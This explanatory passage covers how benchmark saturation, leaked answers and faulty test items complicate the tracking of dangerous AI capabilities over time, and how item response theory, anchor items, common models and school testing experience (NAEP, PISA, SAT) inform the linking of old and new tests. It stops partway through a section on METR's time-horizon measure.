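# How replacing retired benchmarks affects the tracking of dangerous AI capabilities over time

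## Why AI tests are retired and how results from different tests are put on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. A dangerous-capability test is a benchmark whose tasks are relevant to serious harm. These tasks include correcting the instructions for a biology experiment, breaking into a computer system, and carrying out AI research without human help. Testers want to know the most a model can do, since a malicious user would also try to get the most out of it. To find out, they adjust the prompts, tools and amount of computation they give the model, a process called elicitation.

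AI companies have treated low scores on such tests as a reason to think a model is safe to release. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described this as the implicit argument behind releases up to then in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (from around the start of 2025). The reasoning is that a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to be much use to someone building a biological weapon. Governments also follow the results. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), plots the cyber capability of American and Chinese models against their release dates and draws a trend line through the best of them. Forecasters extend such lines to the date at which they cross some threshold. Costa (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement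 Problem* that this date is meaningful only if the observations behind it are comparable and the uncertainty allows for changes in the measuring instrument.

A single result is of limited use for any of these purposes. An official who learns that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks also wants to know how many last year's best model solved and whether progress is speeding up. But tests stop being useful within a few years, sometimes within months, and their makers replace them with harder ones. New results then can't be compared with old ones unless someone puts both on the same scale. Psychometricians, who study how to measure human abilities, call this linking. AI researchers have taken most of their linking methods from the psychometricians who keep school tests comparable from year to year.

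### Saturation, leaked answers and faulty items

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In CAISI's results from mid-2026, five models from four developers all scored between 95% and 100% on three mathematics tests. On a set of 58 competition problems, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. On ExploitBench, a much harder test in which models try to turn known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks, Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. If Mythos Preview is also better at mathematics, scores on the competition problems are too close to the maximum to show it.

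The most systematic count of such cases comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They went through 61 reports that major developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025 and found 190 benchmarks in them. To these they added widely cited benchmarks from the research literature, then dropped any that lacked clear scoring rules, steady use or an up-to-date leaderboard. They ended with 60 benchmarks, all text-only, and 23 researchers recorded the age, size, format and authorship of each. For every benchmark they took the scores of the five best models and compared the gap between the first and the fifth with the noise in the scores:

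S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / (standard error of that difference)

When the gap is tiny compared with the noise, R is close to 0 and the saturation index S is close to 1. Saturation counts as high when S is at least 0.7, meaning a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, and very high when S is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

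The count of saturated benchmarks, nearly half, is less reliable than their ranking because it depends more on how Akhtar and colleagues computed the noise. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they computed it as if a test of n questions had only √n. For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 400 questions, the saturation index is 0.96 (very high) with an effective size of 20 questions, but 0.44 (moderate) with the full 400. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92).

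The index also ignores how high the scores are, so five models bunched at 10% can look as saturated as five bunched at 97%. The study's definition does separate these cases, using "saturation" for bunching near the ceiling and "stagnation" for bunching anywhere else. The distinction matters a lot for dangerous-capability tests, because scores of 10% on a hacking test are still somewhat reassuring, while scores of 97% are not, and they don't show how far each model's abilities exceed what the test can measure.

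Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated than recent ones. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those released within the past two years, a difference that is not statistically significant with only 60 benchmarks. The figure for recent benchmarks suggests that a new test may not last long. For example, Transformer reports that models matched human experts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023.

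Keeping the test questions private gave no visible protection, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because they have less noise, which the formula for S counts as lower saturation. In conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) point out that rules such as Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks, and that a fixed list of tests in a rule often cannot change as fast as the tests become outdated.

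Tests are also retired because their answers leak. Benchmark questions end up on the web, developers train models on text from the web, and a model can then score well from memory. Developers who see a test's format and typical questions for long enough can also tune their models to it without copying any answers. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) express the usefulness of a single question as the product of two factors. The first is largest when the question's difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and it shrinks as the question becomes too easy or too hard for them. The second is one minus the question's exposure, which runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for a fully known one. This formula is an assumption, not a measurement, but it captures how a test can lose value through poorly matched difficulty and exposure at the same time. Easy questions are also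 more likely to appear word for word in training data, so the remaining useful signal is concentrated in the few hard, unexposed questions. Replacing those requires experts who can still write questions that the best models get wrong, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of such questions rises ever more steeply as models improve.

Faulty items are another reason to retire a test. Some have a wrong answer in the key, some are ambiguous, and some have automatic checks that reject good work, as OpenAI found in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that scores higher has probably had access to the key. Faults can also make more capable models less likely to answer an item correctly. Federiakin (2025) describes such items in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, and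 standard statistical checks can find and remove them. These checks require results for each question, which is one reason for developers and testers to publish such results, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) urges.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as leaks, wrong answers and ambiguity, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. The benchmarks with problems were more often saturated, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9. Faults may speed up saturation, but people may also have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks. These problems make trends harder to interpret because leaks raise scores while wrong answer keys lower them, and a score near the maximum on an old test can reflect both.

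### Why raw scores cannot be chained

Suppose the best model of one year scores 95% on the old test, and the best model of the next year scores 30% on its replacement. We can't tell from these scores whether the second model is weaker than the first, equally capable or far stronger, because nobody knows what the first model would have scored on the new test.

A percentage score depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and switching tests changes the difficulty by an unknown amount. Even within one test, equal gains in percentage don't necessarily reflect equal gains in ability. Federiakin notes that a simple average treats all questions as interchangeable, so it ranks models, but the gaps between their scores aren't meaningful. Going from 50% to 60% and from 85% to 95% both mean ten more correct answers per hundred questions, yet the questions left at the top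 are usually the hard ones. A usable scale has to separate the model's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, or IRT, is a family of statistical models that psychometricians developed for exams, and it does this separating. In its two-parameter form, the chance P that a test-taker gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

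Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Each test-taker has a single ability value that stays the same for every item, and each item has a difficulty value on the same scale. When the two are equal, the exponent is 0, exp(0) is 1, and P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which the expected score is 50%. P approaches 1 without reaching it as ability rises further above difficulty, and approaches 0 as ability falls further below.

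The remaining number, a, is the slope, which sets how sharply the expected score rises as ability passes the difficulty. School testers call it discrimination. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. The success rate is 88% at two units above, 95% at three, 98% at four, and 27% at one unit below. With a slope of 2, the same rise takes half the distance, so a model one unit above the difficulty already succeeds 88% of the time. An item with a steep slope therefore distinguishes very well between models only if their abilities are close to its difficulty.

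*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied this vocabulary to AI, with AI systems as the examinees and tasks as the exam questions. It also used a third parameter for guessing, which matters on multiple-choice tests because a model answering at random scores about 25% when there are four options. The same curve can describe a whole benchmark if P stands for the expected score on that benchmark, as in the worked example below.

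The formula is easier to calculate with when written in terms of the odds of success, P / (1 − P). The natural logarithm of the odds equals a × (ability − difficulty), so when the slope a is 1, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on any item. An analyst with a table of which models solved which items can search for the abilities and difficulties that fit the table best. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) calls this step calibration and uses the Rasch model, the simplest in the family, in which every item has the same slope and only the gap between ability and difficulty matters.

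CAISI (2026) took the same approach in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fitted a one-parameter statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, then rescaled the scores so that 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Unlike a gap between two percentages, this 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 should have more than ten times the odds of success on any given task.

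In an IRT model, the predicted chance of success depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If an analyst fits one model to the old test and another to the new test, the two scales will have unrelated zero points and will be little better than raw percentages for comparing results across the tests. Linking the scales therefore requires a separate method and some overlap between the two sets of data.

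The statistical model defines ability in this sense, so the estimates also depend on that model's assumptions. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same number of correct answers can receive different abilities if their mistakes fall on items with different slopes. The one-parameter model avoids this when the AI models answer the same items, but only by assuming that all slopes are equal. IRT in its usual form also assumes that the abler AI model has the better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the fact that language models do not fit this assumption neatly and can differ systematically in which items suit them.

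The small number of models is another concern. Psychometricians built their estimation tools for exams, where many people answer relatively few questions, but AI benchmarks test relatively few models on many questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods on test results simulated under 18,000 sets of conditions, with starting values from six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models, or when the models' abilities were clustered or lopsided instead of following a bell curve. CAISI's data seems much closer to these difficult conditions, because it covers only 35 models, many of them closely related and from the same few companies.

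### Anchor items and common models

One way to link two tests is to include some questions from the old test, unchanged, in the new one. The analyst already knows how hard these anchor items are, so models' results on them place the models on the old scale. The analyst can then use the same models' results on the new questions to work out how hard those questions are.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues used anchor questions to put AI benchmarks on one scale. They fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to a first dataset, chose about 100 representative questions as anchors and froze their parameters. When they added another dataset, they estimated its parameters while keeping the old anchors fixed. The usual alternative is to re-estimate every parameter whenever a test is added, but that shifts the whole scale, so an ability score published last year no longer means the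 same thing. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted a model's score on the full dataset to within 2 to 3 percentage points, across roughly 400 models. The errors grew substantially when they chose anchors with the steepest slopes, meaning the questions that most sharply separate stronger from weaker models, instead of anchors spread across the range of difficulty.

The result is encouraging about the statistics but doesn't settle the harder problem of applying them in practice. Habba and colleagues added existing datasets in random order to imitate the passage of time, so no test in the experiment was a successor deliberately built to be too hard for older models. They also needed dozens of reference models to estimate the item parameters, and on one of their two suites the results became reliable only at around 100. Few dangerous-capability tests have results from nearly that many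 models.

Anchors also become unreliable if their answers leak into training data. Suppose the anchors have difficulty 3 and a new model's true ability is 2. The model should get 27% of them right. If it has trained on the answers, it gets nearly all of them right, and because the analyst has locked the difficulties, the calculation can only fit this result by raising the model's estimated ability. If that estimate rises to 5 and the model still fails many of the new questions, they are rated harder than they are, and every later model that solves them gets too much credit. A leaked anchor therefore shifts the whole scale, while a leaked question on an ordinary benchmark inflates one model's score by one question.

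An analyst could look for leaked anchors by adapting a method used on translated benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines how translation may make an item harder for reasons specific to that item. The study uses the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking is most stable across languages as anchors to align the two scales, then tests each remaining item for a shift that the general difference between the languages does not explain. If the same check compared two points in time instead of two languages, a leaked anchor would show up as an item that had suddenly become easy while the others had not. This works as long as most of the anchors are clean. If someone posts the whole set online and all the anchors become easier together, the leak would be indistinguishable from real progress.

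The other way to link two tests is to run the same models on both. The old test gives an estimate of each model's ability, and the model's score on the new test then shows how hard that test is. This works better for AI than for schools, because pupils learn between exams and remember questions, while a model with fixed weights can take the new test years later unchanged, if its developer still offers it. The models serve as anchors in place of shared questions, so no questions have to be kept in use and risk leaking. The method also needs only total scores, which are often all that a company publishes.

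CAISI relies on this overlap for its cyber trend. It no longer lists the older hacking tests Cybench and CVE-Bench in its tables of current results, but it keeps them in the calculation as "historical benchmarks", and models with results on both old and new tests connect them on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies the idea to a wide collection of published results to build a longer series than any one benchmark could provide.

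How far scores from two tests can be compared on one scale depends on how alike the tests are. Psychometricians use the term "equating" only when both tests follow the same plan and measure the same ability with about the same difficulty and precision. The scores are then interchangeable, and it should make no difference to test-takers which version they get. "Linking" is a wider term for any method of putting results on one scale, including results from tests that differ in content. A loose link is closer to a prediction of a model's score on the new test from its score on the old one, and it may not hold for models unlike those used to make the link. A new dangerous-capability test will almost never qualify for equating, because its makers wanted it to be harder and usually more realistic. Costa makes this point about MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its successor MMLU-Pro, which changed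 the selection of questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required.

### A worked example with two models

Suppose the old test has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and model A scores 88% on it. The natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or 2.0, so A has an ability of 2.0. Testers then run A on a new, harder test, and it scores 27%, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.0. If the new test also has a slope of 1, A's ability is one unit below the new test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3.0.

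Model B is released a year later and is run only on the new test. It scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that test's difficulty, at 4.0. An earlier model, released a year before A, was run only on the old test and scored 50%, which puts its ability at 0. The three models' abilities are therefore 0, 2.0 and 4.0, a steady gain of two units a year even though the test changed.

Every estimate after the change depends on A's 27% score on the new test. If the testers had elicited A's abilities poorly, with a clumsy prompt or too small a budget, A might have scored only 20%. The log-odds of 20% are −1.4, so the new test's difficulty would come out at 3.4, and B would land at 4.4 with the same score as before. The series would run 0, 2.0, 4.4, and progress from A to B would look about 20% faster than it was, only because A was tested poorly a year earlier. Errors of this size are ordinary.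 When CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 without the developer's recommended prompt format, scores came out 5–10% lower.

This is a case of linking error, the uncertainty in a comparison across tests that comes from the link itself. The extra 0.4 applies to B and to every later model that takes only the new test, so testing more of these models, however carefully, does not reduce it. Chance also contributes to linking error. If each test has 100 questions of equal difficulty, luck in A's two scores alone gives the new test's difficulty a standard error of about 0.4, as large as the error from the bad prompt. Having more models take both tests would reduce the error from chance but would not remove a fault in elicitation that all of them shared.

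The example also assumed that the new test has a slope of 1, which a single common model cannot confirm. A's 27% fits a test with difficulty 3.0 and slope 1 as well as it fits a flatter test with difficulty 4.0 and slope 0.5, but the two versions give different results for B.

| What the analyst assumes | New test's difficulty | B's ability | Progress from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 27%, slope 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
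| A scores 20%, slope 1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| A scores 27%, slope 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| A scores 27%, slope 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Getting the slope wrong by a factor of two does far more harm here than the bad prompt. The reason two common models are necessary is that the relation between the tests is a straight line:

log-odds on the new test = a × (log-odds on the old test) − a × difficulty

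One model that took both tests gives only one point, and many lines can pass through it. A second such model, with a different ability, fixes the line. Suppose model C scored 73% on the old test, which corresponds to an ability of 1.0. It should score 18% on the new test if the slope is 0.5, 12% if the slope is 1, and 5% if the slope is 2. Each of these scores differs from the next by only six or seven questions in a hundred, so two models determine the slope in principle but leave it rather uncertain in practice.

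Costa fitted lines of this sort to real data. For the six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope on the log-odds scale was 0.976, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.793 to 1.159. The central estimate is very close to 1, which would mean that the new test is harder by a fixed amount. But across that interval, B's progress over A in the example could be anything from 1.7 to 2.5 units. The answer also depends on the scale. For the same six models, the slope was 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on the logarithm of the scores. The data do not require the log-odds scale, although it suits scores that cannot go below 0 or above 100%.

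Costa calculates that with six or seven common models, an analyst has an 80% chance of noticing a change in slope only if the change is about 25% or more. Noticing a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 common models, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing common models from different developers and from across the old test's range helps more than adding six more with similar scores.

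The common models' scores on the old test also matter because small changes in a score near 100% cause large changes in the ability estimate. On a test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, a score of 95% means an ability of 2.9 and a score of 98% means 3.9. A difference of three questions in a hundred, which could be three lucky guesses or three errors in the answer key, therefore moves the estimate by one unit, half the progress from A to B. Going from 50% to 53% moves it by only 0.12. If the testers had waited and linked the tests with B instead of A, B would be expected to score 98% on the old test and 73% on the new one. With 100 questions in each test, the standard error of the link would be about 0.75, twice what it is with A. Testers therefore do best to run the old and new tests side by side before the old one saturates.

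## How school testing programmes keep a trend when the test changes

School testers already run old and new tests side by side, a practice they learned after changes to their tests caused problems. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government programme that has tested national samples of schoolchildren since 1969. In 1986 its reading scores fell so far that its staff did not believe them, and the investigation changed how the programme handles new versions of its tests. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, and the SAT, an American college entrance exam, have had the same problem in different forms.

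### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP tests pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 and reports averages for the country and for large groups, never for individuals. Between 1984 and 1986, the average reading score of 17-year-olds dropped sharply. The average for 9-year-olds fell by less, and the average for 13-year-olds rose slightly, according to *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016).

The staff had good reasons to doubt the fall in reading scores. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that results in the other subjects looked normal, and that test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall in reading on their own tests. The staff considered the sampling, the statistics, the types of question and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which had happened on a day of testing, but none of these explained the fall. *The NAEP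 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out the many changes that NAEP had made to its procedures, or estimate their effect from existing data. No group of pupils had taken the 1984 booklets in 1986, so the data could not separate a change in the pupils from a change in the test.

A panel of experts chaired by Haertel also suspected that changes to the test had caused the fall in scores. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the panel found the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and asked pupils more questions about their background. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, which suggested that the changes had mainly hurt weaker pupils. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought instead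 that the fall was real and that schools had caused it by moving away from phonics. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to produce such a drop in two years.

NAEP tested the explanation in 1988 by giving the 1984 version to one group of pupils and the 1986 version to a comparable group, so that any difference in scores had to come from the versions. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) gives the full analysis. Its main conclusion, as summarised in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), was that the declines probably arose because the 1984 questions appeared in different places in the 1986 booklet and alongside different questions.

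The new analysis still showed reading scores declining slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then returning to their 1984 level by 1988. The investigators said they did not fully understand this, and NAEP again withheld the 1986 results. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) attributes the fall "in part" to the changes in order and context. The 1990 report ended with a maxim that testers still repeat, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also told NAEP to use a new question for long-range trends only after the question had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

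The episode exposed a weakness in item response theory, whose formula has no term for the item's position, the neighbouring questions or the time pressure. NAEP's *Context Effects* accepts that every real test has such context effects. They matter most when measuring a small change over time, because a modest effect can be as large as the change.

### A frozen test beside an updated one

NAEP responded by running two tests. The main test can change to follow the curriculum, while the long-term trend test stays the same. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that NAEP began parallel data collections when it redesigned its assessments in 1984, and separated the two programmes after the anomaly.

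According to the National Center for Education Statistics' *NAEP 1999 Long-Term Trend Technical Analysis Report* (2005), pupils taking the long-term trend test received identical reading booklets in seven assessments between 1984 and 1999, with the same questions in the same order. Reading scores on this test can therefore be tracked back to 1971. The main test's content changed so much in the early 1990s that NAEP started new scales, so its reading trend goes back only to 1992.

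Questions can go out of date even when a test is kept unchanged. Kolen cites Zwick's example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had become better at science. Analysts look for such questions after each round and drop them or treat them as new. In 1994 they re-estimated three of the 195 reading questions for this reason. This no longer works when too much of a test is out of date. NAEP gave its long-term science test for the last time in 1999, because the content was badly outdated and nobody was sure how to write comparable replacements.

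The two tests can also produce different results. In 1996, when both covered science, the median eighth-grade boy scored 3 points above the median girl on the main test, while the gap among 13-year-olds on the long-term test was 8.8 points. Because the scales differ, Kolen divided each gap by half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which gave 0.13 for the main test and 0.34 for the long-term test. Kolen suspects that the long-term test's heavier use of multiple-choice questions was partly responsible, though the samples also differed, one being chosen by grade and the other by age. Keeping a test unchanged makes its results comparable over time, but it also preserves what its designers chose to emphasise decades ago.

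### Bridge studies

By 2004 the long-term test had to change, because some questions dated from the late 1960s and NAEP wanted to offer special testing arrangements, called accommodations, to pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. It ran a bridge study, in which one group took the old version under the old conditions and a comparable group took the new one.

NAEP randomly assigned pupils to the old or new version of the test. About 14,000 took the old version in each subject, while 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new mathematics test. According to NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments*, analysts then linked the scales by excluding pupils who had received accommodations and setting the average scores on the two versions equal. They then added the excluded pupils back and recalculated the averages.

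| Average score, 2004 | Old reading test | New reading test | Old mathematics test | New mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 9 | 219 | 216 | 241 | 239 |
| Age 13 | 259 | 257 | 281 | 279 |
| Age 17 | 285 | 283 | 307 | 305 |

Only the three-point gap in reading at age 9 was statistically significant. The small gaps are not strong evidence that the new test matches the old one, because most of the agreement comes from the method. The analysts made the averages equal before they put the accommodated pupils back, so the remaining gaps mainly reflect who took the test. The National Center for Education Statistics' *2004 Bridge Study* also attributes them to the wider range of pupils.

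The results for subgroups are better evidence, because the analysts did not force them to match. If the new questions had measured something different, some groups would probably have scored higher and others lower. NAEP compared results by sex, race, region, type of community and type of school, and found only three measurable differences. Boys aged 9 scored 4 points lower on the new version in both subjects, and 17-year-olds in rural schools scored 4 points lower in mathematics. NAEP continued the trend line on that basis.

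Even a good bridge measures the relation between two tests in only one year. Analysts who use it to convert results from other years assume that the relation was the same then. Kolen points out that changes in teaching could make this assumption false, and that the only way to check is to repeat the bridge. The risk is greater when the test's content changes a lot. Kolen therefore favoured two designs for NAEP: updating the frozen test in small steps, or running overlapping versions of the main test whenever it changed. With overlapping versions, analysts could use later rounds to repair a link that had failed at first.

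### PISA's link error

PISA tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, roughly every three years. Each round repeats some questions from earlier rounds. These repeated questions, called link items, serve as anchor items.

The link is uncertain because the items do not all move together. Between two rounds, one question may become 20 points harder relative to the others and another 20 points easier, perhaps because of a change in layout or in what schools teach. A different selection of link items would have given a slightly different scale. The simplest estimate of this uncertainty, which PISA used in its earlier rounds, treats the link items as a random sample of possible ones:

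link error = (standard deviation of the items' shifts in difficulty) / √(number of link items)

With 36 link items whose shifts have a standard deviation of 24 points, the link error is 24/6, or 4 points. From 2015 the OECD used another method, based on how far countries' earlier averages move when analysts recalculate them on the new scale. In both cases the link error enters a comparison between rounds in the same way:

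standard error of a change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

Suppose a country's average falls from 500 to 490 and each average has a standard error of 3. Without the link error, the standard error of the change is 4.2 points, and the 10-point fall is statistically significant. A link error of 4 raises the standard error of the change to 5.8, and the fall is no longer significant. Testing more pupils reduces the standard errors of the averages but not the link error. An error in the common scale shifts every country's average by the same amount, so it largely cancels out when analysts compare one country's gain with another's.

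In 2015 PISA moved most countries from paper to computers and adopted a more flexible statistical model. The OECD also stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong and treated them as if they had not been part of it. A pupil who answers the first 30 of 40 questions and gets 24 right scores 60% under the old rule and 80% under the new one. (Testers of AI agents face a similar choice when a run hits its time limit.) The OECD did not recalculate its earlier published results under the new methods, and instead included the extra uncertainty in the link errors.

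The OECD tested the effect of moving PISA to computers before making the change. Its *The PISA 2015 field trial mode-effect study* (2016) describes a trial in which some pupils answered questions from past surveys on paper and others answered them on a computer. Some questions were easier on screen and others harder, and the OECD linked the new scores to the old ones using questions that showed no detectable difference.

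That correction helped but did not remove the problem. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison* (2018) reports that gaps of 10 points between the paper and computer groups were still relatively common after essentially the same correction. The gaps also varied by country. *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results*, by the campaign group Save Our Schools, gives average gaps across the three subjects of 13 points in Germany, 7 in Ireland and 2 in Sweden.

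These figures come from trial samples, so they may not carry over exactly to the main survey. If they did, PISA's link error would not fix the problem, because it widens the uncertainty by the same amount for every country, while a German score that is 13 points too low needs an upward correction. Comparisons between countries would also be distorted, because an error of 13 points in one country and 2 in another would not cancel out. FFT Education Datalab says the move to computers might explain part of Scotland's apparent fall in the 2015 rankings, but that there is not enough evidence to tell.

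Later rounds show that a link can be statistically strong but incomplete. In 2022 many items had the same difficulty and slope on paper and on screen, which the OECD takes as support for comparing the averages of countries that used different formats. But many reading questions in the computer version had no paper counterpart, and the shared items don't show how pupils who took the paper test would have done on those questions.

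### Recentring the SAT

The SAT's makers had a simpler problem, since they wanted to change the scale and not what the test measured. They had set the scale in 1941 so that the pupils who took the test that year averaged 500. By the early 1990s a much larger and more varied group was taking it, and the averages were around 425 for the verbal section and 475 for mathematics. A pupil who scored 450 in both sections was therefore above average in verbal and below average in mathematics.

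In 1995 the College Board, which owns the SAT, reset the average verbal and mathematics scores to about 500, using pupils from the 1990 graduating class as the new reference group. It published tables that gave a new score for each old one, so colleges could convert their records and keep their trends. An old score of 500 became 580 in verbal and 520 in mathematics. The national average jumped that year only because the scale had changed.

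The conversion lost information at the top of the scale, where old verbal scores of 730 and above all became 800. Nobody could convert an 800 back or use it to tell the very best pupils apart. Otherwise the method worked well, because the College Board builds successive versions of the SAT to the same tight specification, which makes true equating possible. The makers of the ACT, a rival entrance exam, also produced a conversion table when they revised their test in 1989, but Kolen classes it as a much weaker kind of link. A conversion table between an old AI benchmark and its harder successor would be closer to the ACT's.

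### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI testers have a large advantage over school testing programmes because they can run an old model on both the old and new tests, as METR has done after changing its tasks. NAEP could not go back and give the 1984 booklets to the 17-year-olds of 1986. It had to test other pupils two years later, which is one reason the small remaining dip is still unexplained.

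The advantage lasts only while the model is available, and developers withdraw old models. Testers cannot replace last year's best models once they are withdrawn, whereas a school programme can always draw another random sample of 9-year-olds. There are also far fewer models than pupils. NAEP's bridge had enough pupils to compare boys with girls and rural schools with urban ones, and those comparisons were its best evidence that the two versions measured the same thing. With only five or six models that have taken both tests, an AI tester can hardly check whether a new hacking test favours one developer's models over another's.

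The biggest difference from AI benchmarking is that pupils' scores change much more slowly than AI models' scores. In the latest long-term results, 9-year-olds' average reading score was 10 points higher than in 1971, on a 500-point scale, according to the LA School Report. For 13-year-olds, Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students but warning signs for teens* (2026) describes reading performance as essentially the same as 50 years ago. A test that was the right difficulty for pupils in 1971 is still about the right difficulty now, so it could be frozen. A frozen AI benchmark soon saturates, so a long series needs many links, and their errors add up. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.4 units, as in the worked example in the previous section, a comparison across five links has a standard error of about 0.9.

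However, fast progress also makes crude links more useful. NAEP had to worry about a 3-point effect because real changes over decades were only a few times larger. In the worked example, models gained 2 units a year, so it would be clear that they had improved even with an error of 0.4. But an error of that size would make it hard to tell whether they had improved faster than the year before, which forecasters often want to know.

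Secrecy is also harder for AI testers. NAEP used to publish some of its questions after each round, which ended the series for those questions because it could not use them again. It could keep the rest secure for decades, partly because no pupil gets a score and so nobody has much reason to prepare. Kolen warned that widespread teaching to the test would threaten the trend if NAEP's results ever carried high stakes. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) find that trends on state tests, which do affect schools, run above NAEP's by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, or a quarter of a standard deviation over a decade, and teaching to the test is one possible cause. AI developers have commercial reasons to do well on benchmarks, and the questions an outside tester sends to a model over the internet pass through the developer's own computers.

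A change in elicitation can distort the trend for AI models as the change in booklet order distorted NAEP's. A tester can keep every question the same and still change what the test measures by giving the model better tools. NAEP's staff noticed their error because a collapse in reading within two years was hard to believe and other tests showed nothing like it. A sudden jump in a model's hacking score is easier to believe, and it could come from a more capable model, a better prompt or leaked answers. A tester could not identify the cause from the size of the jump alone. They would also need to run the old test under the old conditions at the same time as the new one, which NAEP did not do in 1986.

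## METR's time-horizon series and its changes of task suite

METR's best-known test measures how long a task an AI model can complete. METR uses it to plot models from OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to the leading models of 2026 on a single chart. When METR changed the test in January 2026, it ran some models on both the old and new tasks, and it checked a change of software separately from the change of tasks. NAEP had not taken these precautions in 1986.

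The chart plots the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

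### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of self-contained tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. Most come from HCAST, a collection of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. SWAA adds short software tasks, some of which take a person only seconds, and RE-Bench adds a few machine learning research problems.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. They have an average of about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the task counts as 60 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 75. *On the estimation and validity of AI time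 horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in suite 1.1 have no reliable human times. METR relies on expert estimates for most of these.

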